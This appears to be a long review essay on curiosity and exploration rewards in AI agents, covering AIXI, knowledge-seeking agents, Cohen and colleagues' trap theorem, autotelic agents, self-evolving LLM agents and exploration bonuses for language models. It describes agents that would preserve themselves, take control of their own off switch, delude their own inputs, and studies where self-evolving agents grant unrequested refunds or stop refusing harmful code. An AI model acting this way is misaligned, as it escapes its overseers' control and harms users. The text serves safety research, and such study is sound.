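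AIXI, the idealised reward-maximiser, seems to value information only for the reward it may bring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 from then on. A simplified AIXI should try the second action early, but if it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt is no longer worth the lost reward, so it never finds out whether the action's reward changes. An agent that placed enough value on reducing uncertainty would try again. The example seems to count against Hayashi and Takahashi, who argue that AIXI chooses actions in a way equivalent to minimising expected free energy, and that ideal planning therefore includes a drive to reduce uncertainty.

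Active-inference agents usually plan at run time, recalculating the score before they act. If a programmer deletes the information term from that score, the agent stops seeking information for its own sake at its next decision. An agent trained with VIME may keep exploring after the programmer deletes its bonus, because the bonus has already shaped the weights of its policy.

### Knowledge-seeking agents

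In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau went further and made knowledge the agent's whole objective. Like AIXI, the agent considers every computable environment, but it needs no reward from a teacher. It tries to explore its world in the best possible way, so it never has to choose between exploring and collecting reward.

The first version, from 2011, seeks observations it considers improbable. In a deterministic world, an improbable observation always rules out hypotheses. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, by Leike and Hutter (2015), reports that this agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. This means the value of its behaviour, measured by its own objective, converges to the best value that an agent that knew the environment could achieve from the same position. The guarantee doesn't cover opportunities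 the agent has already lost.

In the key world, the first version would get stuck at the screen, like an agent rewarded for prediction error. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, therefore rewarded information gain instead of improbability. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the two objectives coincide when every environment under consideration is deterministic but differ when some are random.

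In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter built small versions of these agents that plan six steps ahead in a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. One tile, the dispenser, gives reward three quarters of the time. In the first experiment, the agents knew everything except where the dispenser was. After finding it, the improbability-seeking agents stayed there because its irregular rewards were the only randomness left. The information-seeking agent had nothing more to learn and wandered at random.

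In the second experiment, the agents were also unsure about the maze's layout. The information-seeking agent now explored considerably more than the others. In one run, it found the dispenser early, ignored the reward and had discovered over 90% of the maze by step 440. The agent's goals therefore depended on what its designers had left uncertain. The maze contained nothing to pick up, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the agent would gather tools. But the random wandering is what one would expect from a planner that seeks only information and has none left to gain.

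### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau asked what four idealised agents would do if they could control their own inputs. Their "delusion box" sits between the world and the agent's senses, and the agent can program it to show anything. They compared the agents first with the box alone and then in a world that could also rewrite the agent's code.

| Agent | What it seeks | What it does with the box | When the world can rewrite its code |
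|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward signal | Sets the signal to its maximum | Acts like an agent that seeks only survival |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a goal | Shows itself those observations | Finds safety first, or pursues the goal outside the box |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | Makes its inputs predictable | Tries to survive, but the box blinds it to threats |
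| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out hypotheses | Avoids relying on it | Protects itself and keeps exploring |

The reward-seeking agent uses the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. If it averages a reward of 0.5 without the box, it starts using the box by the time it puts the probability that the box exists at two thirds. From then on it gets the maximum reward at every step, and it can lose only the code that keeps the box running. Its best behaviour then matches that of an agent designed only to preserve itself.

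The box doesn't help a knowledge-seeking agent. In the key world, the agent could use it to show the lamp in the third locked room, but it would know that it had programmed the picture and would still have 3 bits of uncertainty. Orseau told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that an agent can't fake new knowledge because it already knows what it would be putting there. The 2011 version is an exception because it can mistake noise for information, and Orseau accepts that staring at a detuned television might count as self-delusion. The argument also assumes that the agent can foresee its own inputs perfectly, but Lewandowski and colleagues trained an agent of limited capacity that kept earning a learning reward from its own actions.

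Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. They present most of their results as informal arguments, and they judge an agent by whether it does what its designer specified, not by whether people would be safe around it. A reward-seeking agent might need little from the world beyond protection for its box, while a knowledge-seeking agent has to keep interacting with the world to gain knowledge.

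### Would it acquire resources?

Instruments, computing power, access and time all help an agent learn, so rewarding it for knowledge can lead it to acquire these resources. In the key world, for example, the agent fetches the key because the lamp is behind a locked door.

However, an agent can sometimes use an instrument to get information without gaining access to more rooms. Suppose it can take one action to switch on a camera that shows all eight rooms at the next step. Using the camera is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 bits, compared with 1.70 for the search, so the agent should prefer the camera even with an extra penalty of almost 1 bit. It then has no use for the key. An agent rewarded for empowerment would prefer the key, because a camera doesn't let it reach any more rooms.

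Orseau's theory can't show whether knowledge-seeking agents would seek more computing power, because its ideal agents already have an unlimited amount. A real agent with too little memory to learn what it observes would have the same reason to add memory as the learning-progress agent that bought a memory upgrade.

Ring and Orseau's agent protects itself for the sake of future knowledge, so it has a reason to keep existing only as long as it expects to learn more by doing so. Suppose an agent that leaves through the exit sees a light, either red or green, just before the episode ends. Leaving is then worth 1 bit. An agent that hasn't found the lamp should search for it first, because the search is worth more than 1 bit and the light will still be there afterwards. Once it has found the lamp, it should leave to learn the light's colour, even though leaving ends the episode.

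How soon that happens depends on which kind of uncertainty the agent is rewarded for reducing. Suppose the lamp moves to a random room each episode. An agent rewarded for learning the rules of its world soon learns that the location is random and has nothing left to gain, but an agent rewarded for learning the current state gains up to 3 bits in every episode and always has a reason to fetch the key. VIME and the information-seeking version of Orseau's agent use the first kind of reward. Epistemic value in active inference usually includes the second, so in a changing world it may never run out.

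Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent whose initial beliefs have finite entropy can gain only a finite amount of information. The limit is 3 bits in the key world, but for an agent trying to understand physics or human society it could be high enough to justify acquiring instruments for centuries. The agent's time horizon also matters. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent values only what it will know a fixed distance into the future, so it loses nothing by spending most of that time collecting equipment if it finishes learning by then.

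An information reward gives an agent no direct reason to keep resources from other people, but it also doesn't count what the agent destroys by investigating. If the agent doesn't know how the vase in the hall would shatter, breaking it provides information. The agent would have to break the vase only once, whereas the coverage agent did so in half of its episodes, but an irreplaceable vase would still be lost for good.

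### Exploring into traps

Thorough exploration can also destroy the agent. Cohen and colleagues study agents that are never reset and must eventually perform optimally in any computable environment. They assume the true environment has no "heaven", meaning no course of action that brings nearly maximal reward forever. They prove that for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

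In the proof, the agent can never rule out a computable world that looks exactly like the real one so far but gives maximal reward forever after one more try at something, no matter how often it has already tried and failed. To be optimal in that world, the agent has to try again, and the same is true of every behaviour it could carry out. If each attempt at something dangerous has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and that chance falls towards zero as the attempts continue.

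The theorem covers acquisition too, since the event could be the agent taking control of its own off switch. An agent that explores this thoroughly will eventually take control of the switch unless the opportunity disappears, even if it has no preference for control, because it tries everything. But the theorem doesn't imply that the agent keeps what it acquires, and it sets no limit on how long this takes. It also applies to agents that can't rule out any computable world, which is a much stronger requirement than training places on an ordinary policy.

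Agents that seek only knowledge partly avoid the problem. Orseau and colleagues show that their information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, where it would stop learning. But an agent can plan around a trap only if it already has some reason to suspect the trap exists, and it may not recover from its first visit to a dangerous place.

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects more information from watching the mentor act. Otherwise it does whatever it expects will earn the most reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of handing over control falls to zero.

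They tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that subtracted 30 points at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee let the mentor act for it on about 7% of steps and scored higher on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee used information gain to decide when to ask for help, so it never had to take a risk to learn. It could still run into danger while pursuing reward, and the method depends on a mentor who avoids the dangers that matter.

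### Knowledge without an agent

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 to separate understanding from action. Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would use them to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high.

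Given records of three empty rooms in the key world, such a system would assign a 20% probability to the lamp being in each of the other five. If asked which room to open next, it could calculate that opening any of the five would provide an expected 0.72 bits of information. It would have no reason to fetch the key, resist being switched off or obtain a better computer, because its training would reward accurate answers about the data it was given, not collecting more data.

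This depends on keeping the system's answers from affecting its own score. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent also tries only to predict correctly, but it can change its inputs, so it makes them easier to predict. A question-answering system could have a similar incentive if training rewarded forecasts that came true because people acted on them.

It also matters who or what acts on the system's suggestions. If a researcher reads a suggestion and decides whether to fetch the key, a person still decides whether to acquire it. If a program automatically runs whichever experiment the system rates as most informative, the program and the system together are again a knowledge-seeking agent, with the drive to seek information now in the program's rule for choosing experiments.

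## What do agents that set their own goals accumulate?

An agent can also choose its own goals and earn a reward for reaching them. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) calls such agents autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". Autotelic agents are designed to accumulate a repertoire of skills, where a skill is a goal together with a policy that can reach it. Whether such an agent comes to value competence in general, or gathers things for goals it hasn't set yet, depends on what its training rewards.

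### The autotelic loop

A goal in these systems consists of a short description, which the policy receives as input, and a test of whether the agent has succeeded. In each round, the agent generates possible goals, selects one, attempts it, judges the result and learns from it. Designers fix much of this in simple agents, while advanced agents learn more of it.

| Step | Simple agent | More advanced agent |
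|---|---|---|
| Generate goals | The designer defines the possible goals | A trained model produces goals from past experience |
| Select a goal | A rule uses the agent's record of success | A second trained policy proposes goals |
| Attempt it | The trained policy acts | The trained policy acts |
| Judge success | The designer supplies the test | A trained network supplies the test |
| Learn | The designer's algorithm updates the policy | The algorithm also updates the parts that produce and judge goals |

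Agents can also learn from failed attempts. If an agent in the key world aims for the fifth locked room and ends up in the third, the training program can relabel the attempt as a success at reaching the third. The agent then learns much more from the same amount of experience.

Most agents that learn their goals can only propose ones similar to what they have already seen. An algorithm called IMAGINE avoids this limit by recombining the words of earlier goals, so an agent that has picked up a red object and grown a blue plant might try to grow a red plant.

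### Choosing goals by learning progress

In a large set of goals, many are too easy or impossible, and practising them is a waste of time. Learning progress, which can serve as a reward for better predictions, can also guide the choice of goals. Many systems use its absolute value:

absolute learning progress = |current success rate − earlier success rate|

Suppose an agent's success rate at entering the fifth locked room has risen from 20% to 50%, while its success rate at entering the screen room has fallen from 90% to 80%. The absolute changes are 0.3 and 0.1, so an agent that selects goals in proportion to them practises entering the locked room 75% of the time and the screen room 25%. Using absolute changes makes the agent return to a skill it is forgetting. Designers usually have the agent pick some goals at random as well, because a goal it has never reached shows no progress. If a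 fifth of the choices are random, the split becomes 70% to 30%.

The learning-progress rule also avoids a version of the noisy-TV problem. An agent whose goal was to see any of four particular images on entering the screen room would succeed half the time, however long it practised. A rule that favours goals of medium difficulty would keep choosing this goal, even though the agent's learning progress on it is zero apart from sampling error.

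The policy receives reward only for reaching the selected goal, not for making learning progress. It therefore has no incentive to forget a skill and relearn it, even though doing so would raise the measured progress.

### Practising thousands of goals

When an agent has thousands of goals, it attempts most of them too rarely for anyone to measure its progress on each. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) had a language model estimate that progress instead. Their agent, a small model with 248 million parameters, played a text game in which it picked up and combined objects. They gave it 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible, such as growing a lion in a scene without the water needed to obtain plants. Only 0.1% of the goals involved growing carnivores.

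A second copy of the model predicts the policy's chance of success at each goal and learns from the results of recent attempts. The system also keeps older versions of this predictor and calculates absolute learning progress from the difference between the old and new predictions. Because the model represents similar goals in similar ways, practice at one goal also updates the predictions for similar ones.

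Gaven and colleagues trained agents for 500,000 episodes in each of eight runs. MAGELLAN was the only method to reach 90% success in every category without experts grouping the goals in advance. Agents that tracked each goal separately never mastered the carnivore goals. A method that used the expert groups learned faster, because it could set aside all the impossible goals at once. On goals withheld from training, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the expert groups and 0.53 for separate tracking.

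The policy and the predictor had separate trainable weights, which made training more stable. The preference for goals with high learning progress is therefore outside the policy, in the predictor and the selection rule, so someone could use the policy without either.

### Turning goals into skills

Carta, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *HERAKLES*, let an agent build harder skills out of easier ones. Their system works in three steps:

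1. A language model with 7 billion parameters picks subgoals for the current goal, mostly ones that a much smaller network can already achieve.
2. The small network carries out each subgoal using elementary actions, such as moving or collecting wood.
3. If the whole sequence reaches the goal, the small network trains on it until it can reach that goal directly. The language model can then use the goal as a subgoal for something harder.

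Carta and colleagues tested this in a version of Crafter with 17 goals and no hunger, thirst or monsters. The researchers supplied the goals, and MAGELLAN selected among them for every method. After 250,000 steps, HERAKLES scored 39.1 on a measure that gives extra weight to rare achievements. BOSS, which starts with skills learned from demonstrations, scored 27.6, and a language model choosing elementary actions scored 23.6. The other methods were ahead at first but levelled off. When asked to collect four pieces of wood, which it had never practised, HERAKLES succeeded 91% of the time and BOSS 55%. HERAKLES was worse at making a wooden pickaxe, succeeding in 47% of attempts compared with 75% for the language model without subgoals.

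Harder goals also need more materials. The goal of collecting wood requires only one piece, but making an iron pickaxe from nothing takes five pieces of wood, five of stone, one of coal and one of iron, if crafting uses them up. Training still gives the agent no credit for a surplus, even though carrying wood may make the next goal easier, because the return for each goal ends when the agent reaches it.

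Agents that set their own goals can accumulate three things that are easy to confuse: competence, stored skills and outside resources. Competence is in the network's weights, so it is present wherever the policy is used. Stored skills, such as Voyager's programs, are files that other agents can use and an operator can delete. Outside resources, such as wood or access to an account, are part of the environment, and a reset can remove them.

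An agent can build up a large library of skills and become slightly less capable. In their survey of agent skills, Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which skills curated for the agents raised their success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points.

### Does practising many goals teach an agent to value capability?

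The reward in the standard loop gives little direct reason to expect this. When the goal is to reach the exit in the key world, the agent still does better to leave the key behind, even if it has mastered eight other goals that need the key. The agent also knows its goal before it acts, so it doesn't have to take the key just in case.

Practice could still produce a habit of taking the key whatever the goal. Suppose the agent has mastered the exit and the screen room and is still improving at the eight locked rooms. If it picks a fifth of its goals at random and the rest by learning progress, 96% of them need the key, compared with 80% if it picked them all at random. Training would discourage the habit only in the 4% of attempts where the goal is the exit or the screen room.

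The part of a system that is rewarded for choosing useful goals seems more likely to develop a general value for capability. Colas and colleagues describe systems that train a second policy to propose goals that are neither too easy nor impossible. This training gives the second policy an incentive to keep the agent improving, but it can only propose goals.

Absolute-Zero combines the two roles in one language model, which proposes coding tasks it can learn from and then solves them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) found that such models scored worse on safety tests after this training, although the training tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. The study tested how the models handled harmful requests, not whether they sought more skills or resources. It is therefore an open question whether choosing and solving its own tasks teaches a model to value capability in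 general.

### Language models that set their own tasks

Developers can also have a pretrained language model set its own tasks without further training. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, tools to list, read and write files, and prompted it to be curious. In each run, the model set itself a task, tried to solve it and could save notes for later runs.

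When no user made requests, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker and several programs that test for perfect and square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such exercises are common in training data. The agent solved its tasks well but had trouble building on them. If it forgot to record a finished task, it often set itself the same one again. It explored its files only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then often got stuck rereading the same ones. When a user asked for more novel tasks, it complied in the next run but didn't save the request, so the effect didn't last.

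This was an informal study of one small model, but the agent showed little sign of a drive to accumulate. It even failed to keep information that would have helped it follow its prompt.

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) ran six leading models of the time, three times each, and told them they had no task and could do what they wanted. The agents carried out projects in seven of the 18 runs, experimented on their own thinking in four, and mostly philosophised about their own nature in the other seven. One agent set out to "build a rich knowledge base" and went on to design an algorithm based on ant colonies.

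After ten cycles of activity, the average number of memory entries ranged from 5.7 for Grok 4 to 31.7 for Claude Opus 4.1. These counts are a poor measure of accumulation, because OpenAI's o3 saved about a third as many entries as Opus but wrote nearly as much text to memory.

The behaviour was partly prompted, since the instructions described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and as having a lasting memory. The agents could only write to memory and message an operator, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have gathered outside resources.

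### When accumulated experience makes agents less safe

Shao and colleagues call it "misevolution" when an agent's attempts to improve itself have unintended bad effects. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on software repairs and saved the strategies it learned. With those strategies in its context, the agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of those requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

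Agents also went wrong by relying on memories of good ratings. A customer-service agent offered refunds nobody had asked for, and a medical agent told a gunshot victim to breathe deeply. In a simulation of 100 customer interactions, the service agent's behaviour was stable until about round 60, then got much worse after it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it.

Shao and colleagues tested tools in two ways. In the first, an agent made a tool for a harmless task and then faced a similar task where security mattered. In the second, they hid malicious code in popular software projects and checked whether the agent refused to turn those projects into tools. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated these tests and the one with misleading memories on 11 mostly newer models. The table shows how often the outcome was unsafe.

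| Test | Shao and colleagues, 2025 | Liu and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading memories | 72% on average | 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 63–80% for the other ten |
| Reusing tools the agent had made | 56–76% | 24–56% |
| Adopting malicious projects | 93–99.7% | 82–95% |

The replication wasn't independent, because several researchers worked on both studies. Its memory test had only ten cases in each of four fields, and ten of the models already acted unsafely in 40–80% of the sales cases without any memories. The clearest change was in customer service, where the same ten models went from almost no unsafe responses without memories to at least 90% with them.

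A reminder that outside code might be unsafe cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's adoption of malicious projects from 86% to 3%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 95% to 3%. It made almost no difference to Kimi K2. Apparently, at least two of the models could identify malicious projects but didn't check for them without a reminder.

### Why these harms don't show a drive to acquire

In most of these experiments, the agent didn't decide to accumulate anything. The researchers wrote the misleading memories themselves, and in the malicious-project test they asked the agent to turn a project into a tool. Nobody measured whether agents saved more memories or tools than their tasks required.

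A better explanation for much of the harm is that records of completed tasks encourage an agent to act. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models experience from harmless tasks only, without changing their weights. On a test of harmful web tasks, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 37% to 51% as it gathered experience. When the researchers replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%. The records showed the agent how to carry out tasks but not when to refuse. Showing the agent more records at a time made it less safe. Including examples of refusals made it safer but led it to refuse some harmless requests.

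An agent can also become less safe without accumulating anything. Shao and colleagues let a program redesign how a coding agent produced its answers. In the design that worked best for coding, the agent wrote three answers and combined them, often favouring the most detailed. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

Accumulated material can make agents safer. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some rewrote their own core instructions. When the researchers gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models, all four resisted hidden malicious commands slightly or considerably better than before. About a third of the most popular posts discussed safety, which may explain the improvement.

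If the harm comes from stored material, removing that material should help. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tested this by removing the agents' memories, and attacks then succeeded much less often. By contrast, the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that once a dangerous tool has proved useful, it stays in the library for good, which makes the growth of tools an "irreversible ratchet". This could happen if nobody checks the library, or if many later tools depend on the dangerous one. But the tool stays because of the rule for keeping tools, and a developer can change that rule or delete the tool without retraining the model.

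## Does an exploration bonus leave a lasting drive in the trained agent?

Switching off an exploration bonus doesn't undo the changes it has already made to the policy's weights, so it removes less than deleting a stored tool does. The policy may keep exploring without the bonus, or it may have learned only how to do its task.

### Being rewarded for something and wanting it

Designers usually add an exploration bonus to help the agent solve a task. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. Designers who add an exploration bonus mix the two on purpose, and the worry is that the agent will keep exploring when it no longer helps with the task.

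Whether an exploration bonus leaves a lasting drive depends on what reward does to a policy. Alex Turner, who worked on the power-seeking theorems, has also argued that reward is not the optimization target. In policy-gradient methods, the training algorithm uses the reward to set how much to strengthen the actions that came before it. Training therefore strengthens whatever in the network produced those actions, which need not have anything to do with reward. The policy doesn't normally receive the reward as an input and choose actions to get more of it.

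Suppose a novelty bonus in the key world has led the agent to fetch the key and enter new rooms. The agent might have learned to look for unfamiliar places, to open locked doors, or simply to pick up keys. If every unfamiliar room in training is behind a locked door, all three tendencies earn about the same bonus, so training does little to favour one over another. In a building with many keys and no locks, only the third would lead the agent to collect keys.

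The argument doesn't cover every agent design. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question on an AI safety forum, cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. An agent that predicts the reward of each plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction does pursue reward, including any curiosity term in it. Language models also complicate the argument, because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen their existing reasoning about reward.

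*Two notions of a goal* adds that after training stops, the measure used in training no longer affects what the agent does. But some agents keep learning after deployment, and a bonus still in use would keep shaping them.

People also disagree about whether advanced AI would be curious at all. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* argues that a capable AI has to do much of what curiosity makes people do, such as noticing and investigating surprises, but could do it because knowledge is useful, without valuing knowledge as an end. One commenter replies that powerful minds "will have curiosity drives, at least by default". An agent has to be quite capable before it can work out that exploring is worthwhile, and a curiosity reward is an effective way to get it to that point.

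This is a good reason to expect developers to use curiosity rewards, but it doesn't show that the curiosity would survive once the rewards stopped. Another commenter argues that agents learn curiosity only when it benefits them. Their world must contain something worth finding, and they must remember what they find and live long enough to use it. If that is right, further training should weaken an agent's tendency to explore where exploring lowers its reward, but may leave it unchanged where exploring has no effect on reward.

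### Bonuses that leave the best behaviour unchanged

A designer can also build the bonus so that it can't change which behaviour is best. This was already possible for bonuses based on a fixed score for each state, but novelty depends on what the agent has seen before. Lidayan and colleagues extend the method to such bonuses by treating learning itself as a decision problem, where the state includes the agent's whole history as well as its current position. A learning algorithm is a policy that maps histories to actions, and the best one earns the highest expected return over the agent's life, counting any reward it gives up while learning.

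They divide the value of a state into the value of the information the agent has gathered and the value of opportunity, which is the reward the agent could expect from its current position if it had learned nothing. In the key world, knowing which room holds a reward has information value, and holding the key has opportunity value. A bonus helps when it tracks these values and misleads the agent when it doesn't. For example, a bonus for prediction error rewards the agent for watching a noisy television.

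The bonus they propose is

bonus = γφ(h′) − φ(h)

where φ, the potential, is a score for the history, and h′ is the history after the next action. They prove that a bonus of this form never changes which learning algorithm is best, and that no other form can guarantee this.

For example, let φ be the number of rooms the agent has entered, counting the hall, with γ = 0.9. Entering a first side room gives a bonus of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. Each step the agent then stays there gives 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, so the discounted total over an endless run is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. An agent that never leaves the hall gets −0.1 a step, which also adds up to −1. Every other route gives the same total, because each step subtracts the potential that the step before it added. The bonus rewards the agent for entering a new room immediately and subtracts that reward later, so it can encourage an agent early in training to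 explore without changing what an ideal learner would do.

Lidayan and colleagues tested this on a gambling problem with two levers, one paying out 90% of the time and the other 10%. A training algorithm had to produce an agent that could find and use the better lever within ten pulls. Without a bonus, agents early in training switched levers too often, so the researchers counted how often the agent pulled whichever lever had paid out first. When they used this count as a potential, training reached the best strategy sooner. When they gave it directly as reward, training settled on an agent that stuck with the first lever to pay out, even if it was the worse one.

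Most reinforcement learning looks for a policy that does well within each episode, and in that setting the bonuses need not cancel out. Lidayan and colleagues also prove that, in this setting, if the potential has an upper limit and never falls during training, it can eventually hardly rise any further. From then on, the best policy for the combined reward is also nearly the best for the task.

Suppose each episode in the key world lasts ten steps, leaving through the exit earns 1, and an agent that has left waits outside until the end. Let φ be the number of different rooms the agent has entered since training began, and suppose it has so far entered only the hall, the exit and the screen room. Each new room then adds 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 to the episode's total. Taking the key, entering four locked rooms and then leaving earns 1.78, compared with 1 for going straight to the exit. Both figures leave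 out the part of the bonus that is the same for every policy. Once the agent has entered every room, the total bonus is the same whatever it does, so going straight to the exit is best again. If φ counted only the rooms entered in the current episode, it would fall at every reset, and visiting the locked rooms before leaving would permanently remain the better choice.

One test had 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. A potential that counted the levers tried so far made the agent try more of them, and the agent still settled on the rewarding lever. A bonus for varied recent choices made another agent keep switching between the rewarding lever and the others.

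The Mountain Car experiment used a harder problem, in which a car has to back up one side of a valley to gain enough speed to climb the other. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until the car reaches the goal. When Lidayan and colleagues rewarded distance from the bottom of the valley, the agent learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using the current distance as a potential prevented this but didn't speed up learning. Using the greatest distance reached so far in training got the agent to the goal sooner without teaching it to avoid it.

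### What the theorems leave open

These results show that the bonus doesn't change which behavior is best for the task, but they don't rule out a drive to explore. If the task requires exploration, as when a reward lies in a randomly chosen locked room, the best learning algorithm searches, and it remains the best when a bonus of this form is added.

The second theorem also doesn't distinguish between policies that do equally well at the task. With γ = 1, taking the key doesn't reduce the return, so a policy that habitually takes keys fully satisfies the guarantee. This case matters for language models because their training commonly sets γ to 1, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). A model then loses no reward by gathering more than it needs, unless the task reward penalises extra steps in some other way.

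The theorems also don't describe what the policy would do in a different building, where looking for unfamiliar rooms and following a memorised route would no longer lead to the same behaviour.

### Fading the bonus or separating the explorer

The simplest way to limit persistence is to reduce the bonus to zero before training ends, so that the last stage rewards only the task. This works only if the last stage can still correct what the agent learned from the bonus. In the key world with γ = 0.9, an agent whose task is to leave loses 0.1 by taking the key, but it can learn this only if it sometimes leaves the key behind.

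Suppose a policy takes the key with probability p, and a single adjustable number sets p through the usual S-shaped curve. A policy-gradient method pushes that number down, on average, at a rate proportional to

0.1 × p × (1 − p)

At p = 0.5, this is 0.025. If the bonus has already raised p to 0.999, it is 0.0001, so unlearning starts 250 times more slowly. With γ = 1, there would be no push to unlearn the habit. The habit could therefore outlast the bonus even though the agent doesn't value keys or novelty in any deeper sense. A designer who fades the bonus should keep some random variation in the agent's actions until the habit has had time to disappear.

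Another approach is to train an exploring policy and an exploiting policy side by side. Never Give Up, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2020, trains a family of policies in one network. The network receives the bonus weight β as an input, and at β = 0 the policy is trained to maximize only the game's score. The exploiting policy also learns from the exploring policies' experience, so it doesn't have to explore to find out what works. Its successor, Agent57, uses separate networks to estimate the value of task reward and of novelty, and a program selects which policy to run in each episode. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the standard human score in all 57 games of an Atari benchmark.

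The operator of such an agent can turn exploration off without retraining by setting β to zero. But the exploring policy is still in the weights, and anyone who can set β can turn it back on. Habits could also carry over from the exploring policies to the exploiting one because they share a network. High game scores don't rule this out, since a harmless detour in a game often lowers the score only slightly.

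### Exploration bonuses for language models

Developers now use exploration bonuses when training language models to reason. The usual reward is for a correct final answer, and models trained on it often settle too early on a narrow range of solutions. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, add a bonus for answers that the model itself considered unlikely. For an answer of T tokens,

bonus = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token)

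They then limit how much this can add to the task reward, r:

total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × bonus)

Here α scales the bonus, κ caps it at a fraction of the task reward, and ω usually shrinks during training. With κ = 4 and ω = 1, for example, a correct answer worth 1 can earn at most 1.25, and a wrong answer worth −1 can earn at most −0.75. Unusual answers earn the most among correct ones, while confident answers lose the most among wrong ones. A second version rewards disagreement between several estimates of how well an answer is going.

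Dai and colleagues report a gain of about three percentage points on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They had first tried counting similar answers, but most answers fell into the same or neighbouring groups, so the counts were a poor measure of novelty.

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, found a measure that worked better. They average the model's internal activations over an answer and compress the result to a list of 512 numbers, h. For a group of answers to the same question,

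bonus = hᵀA⁻¹h, where A = λI + Σ hᵢhᵢᵀ

The sum runs over the group, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. An answer's bonus is large when few other answers have an h that points in the same direction. If seven answers have the same h and an eighth has an h at right angles to it, all of length 1, and λ is close to zero, the seven each get a bonus of about 0.14 and the eighth gets about 1.

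A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this bonus solved as many AIME problems within 80 attempts as a model trained without it solved within 256. The bonus also prevented a common side effect of reinforcement learning, in which the trained model solves fewer problems than the original when both get many attempts. However, the program recalculates A for every group of answers, so an unusual answer earns as large a bonus late in training as it did at the start, unless the designer lowers the bonus weight.

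Tuyls and colleagues also used the same measure without training, to pick a varied set of answers from those a model had already produced. On most tasks, this more than halved the number of answers they had to check from a 14-billion-parameter model before finding a correct one. Here the preference for novelty is entirely in the outer loop, so it can't leave a habit in the model.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adapts the training bonus to tasks whose answers no program can check, and adds a second bonus for usefulness, inspired by Schmidhuber's work on compression. The method standardises both bonuses, then adds them to the reward with a weight of 0.1 each. Standardising undoes any decline in a bonus's size, so the bonus would fade only if its weight were lowered.

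Training can also produce variety without rewarding it directly. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, note that exploration bonuses add objectives that designers have to balance against the task. They instead train a model on the best result among K answers. An answer gets credit for how far it beats the best of the others, so a second correct answer adds nothing and a different approach helps only if it succeeds where the rest fail. Their method improved success within 256 attempts by 5.2% on one model and 2.4% on another, compared with an earlier method with the same aim. Variety is only a means to success under this objective, though a policy could still learn it as a habit.

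The tests in these studies measure how well models solve problems, mostly in mathematics, with some coding and puzzles. They wouldn't show whether a model keeps looking for unusual approaches when a user wants a routine answer, or gathers more information than it needs.

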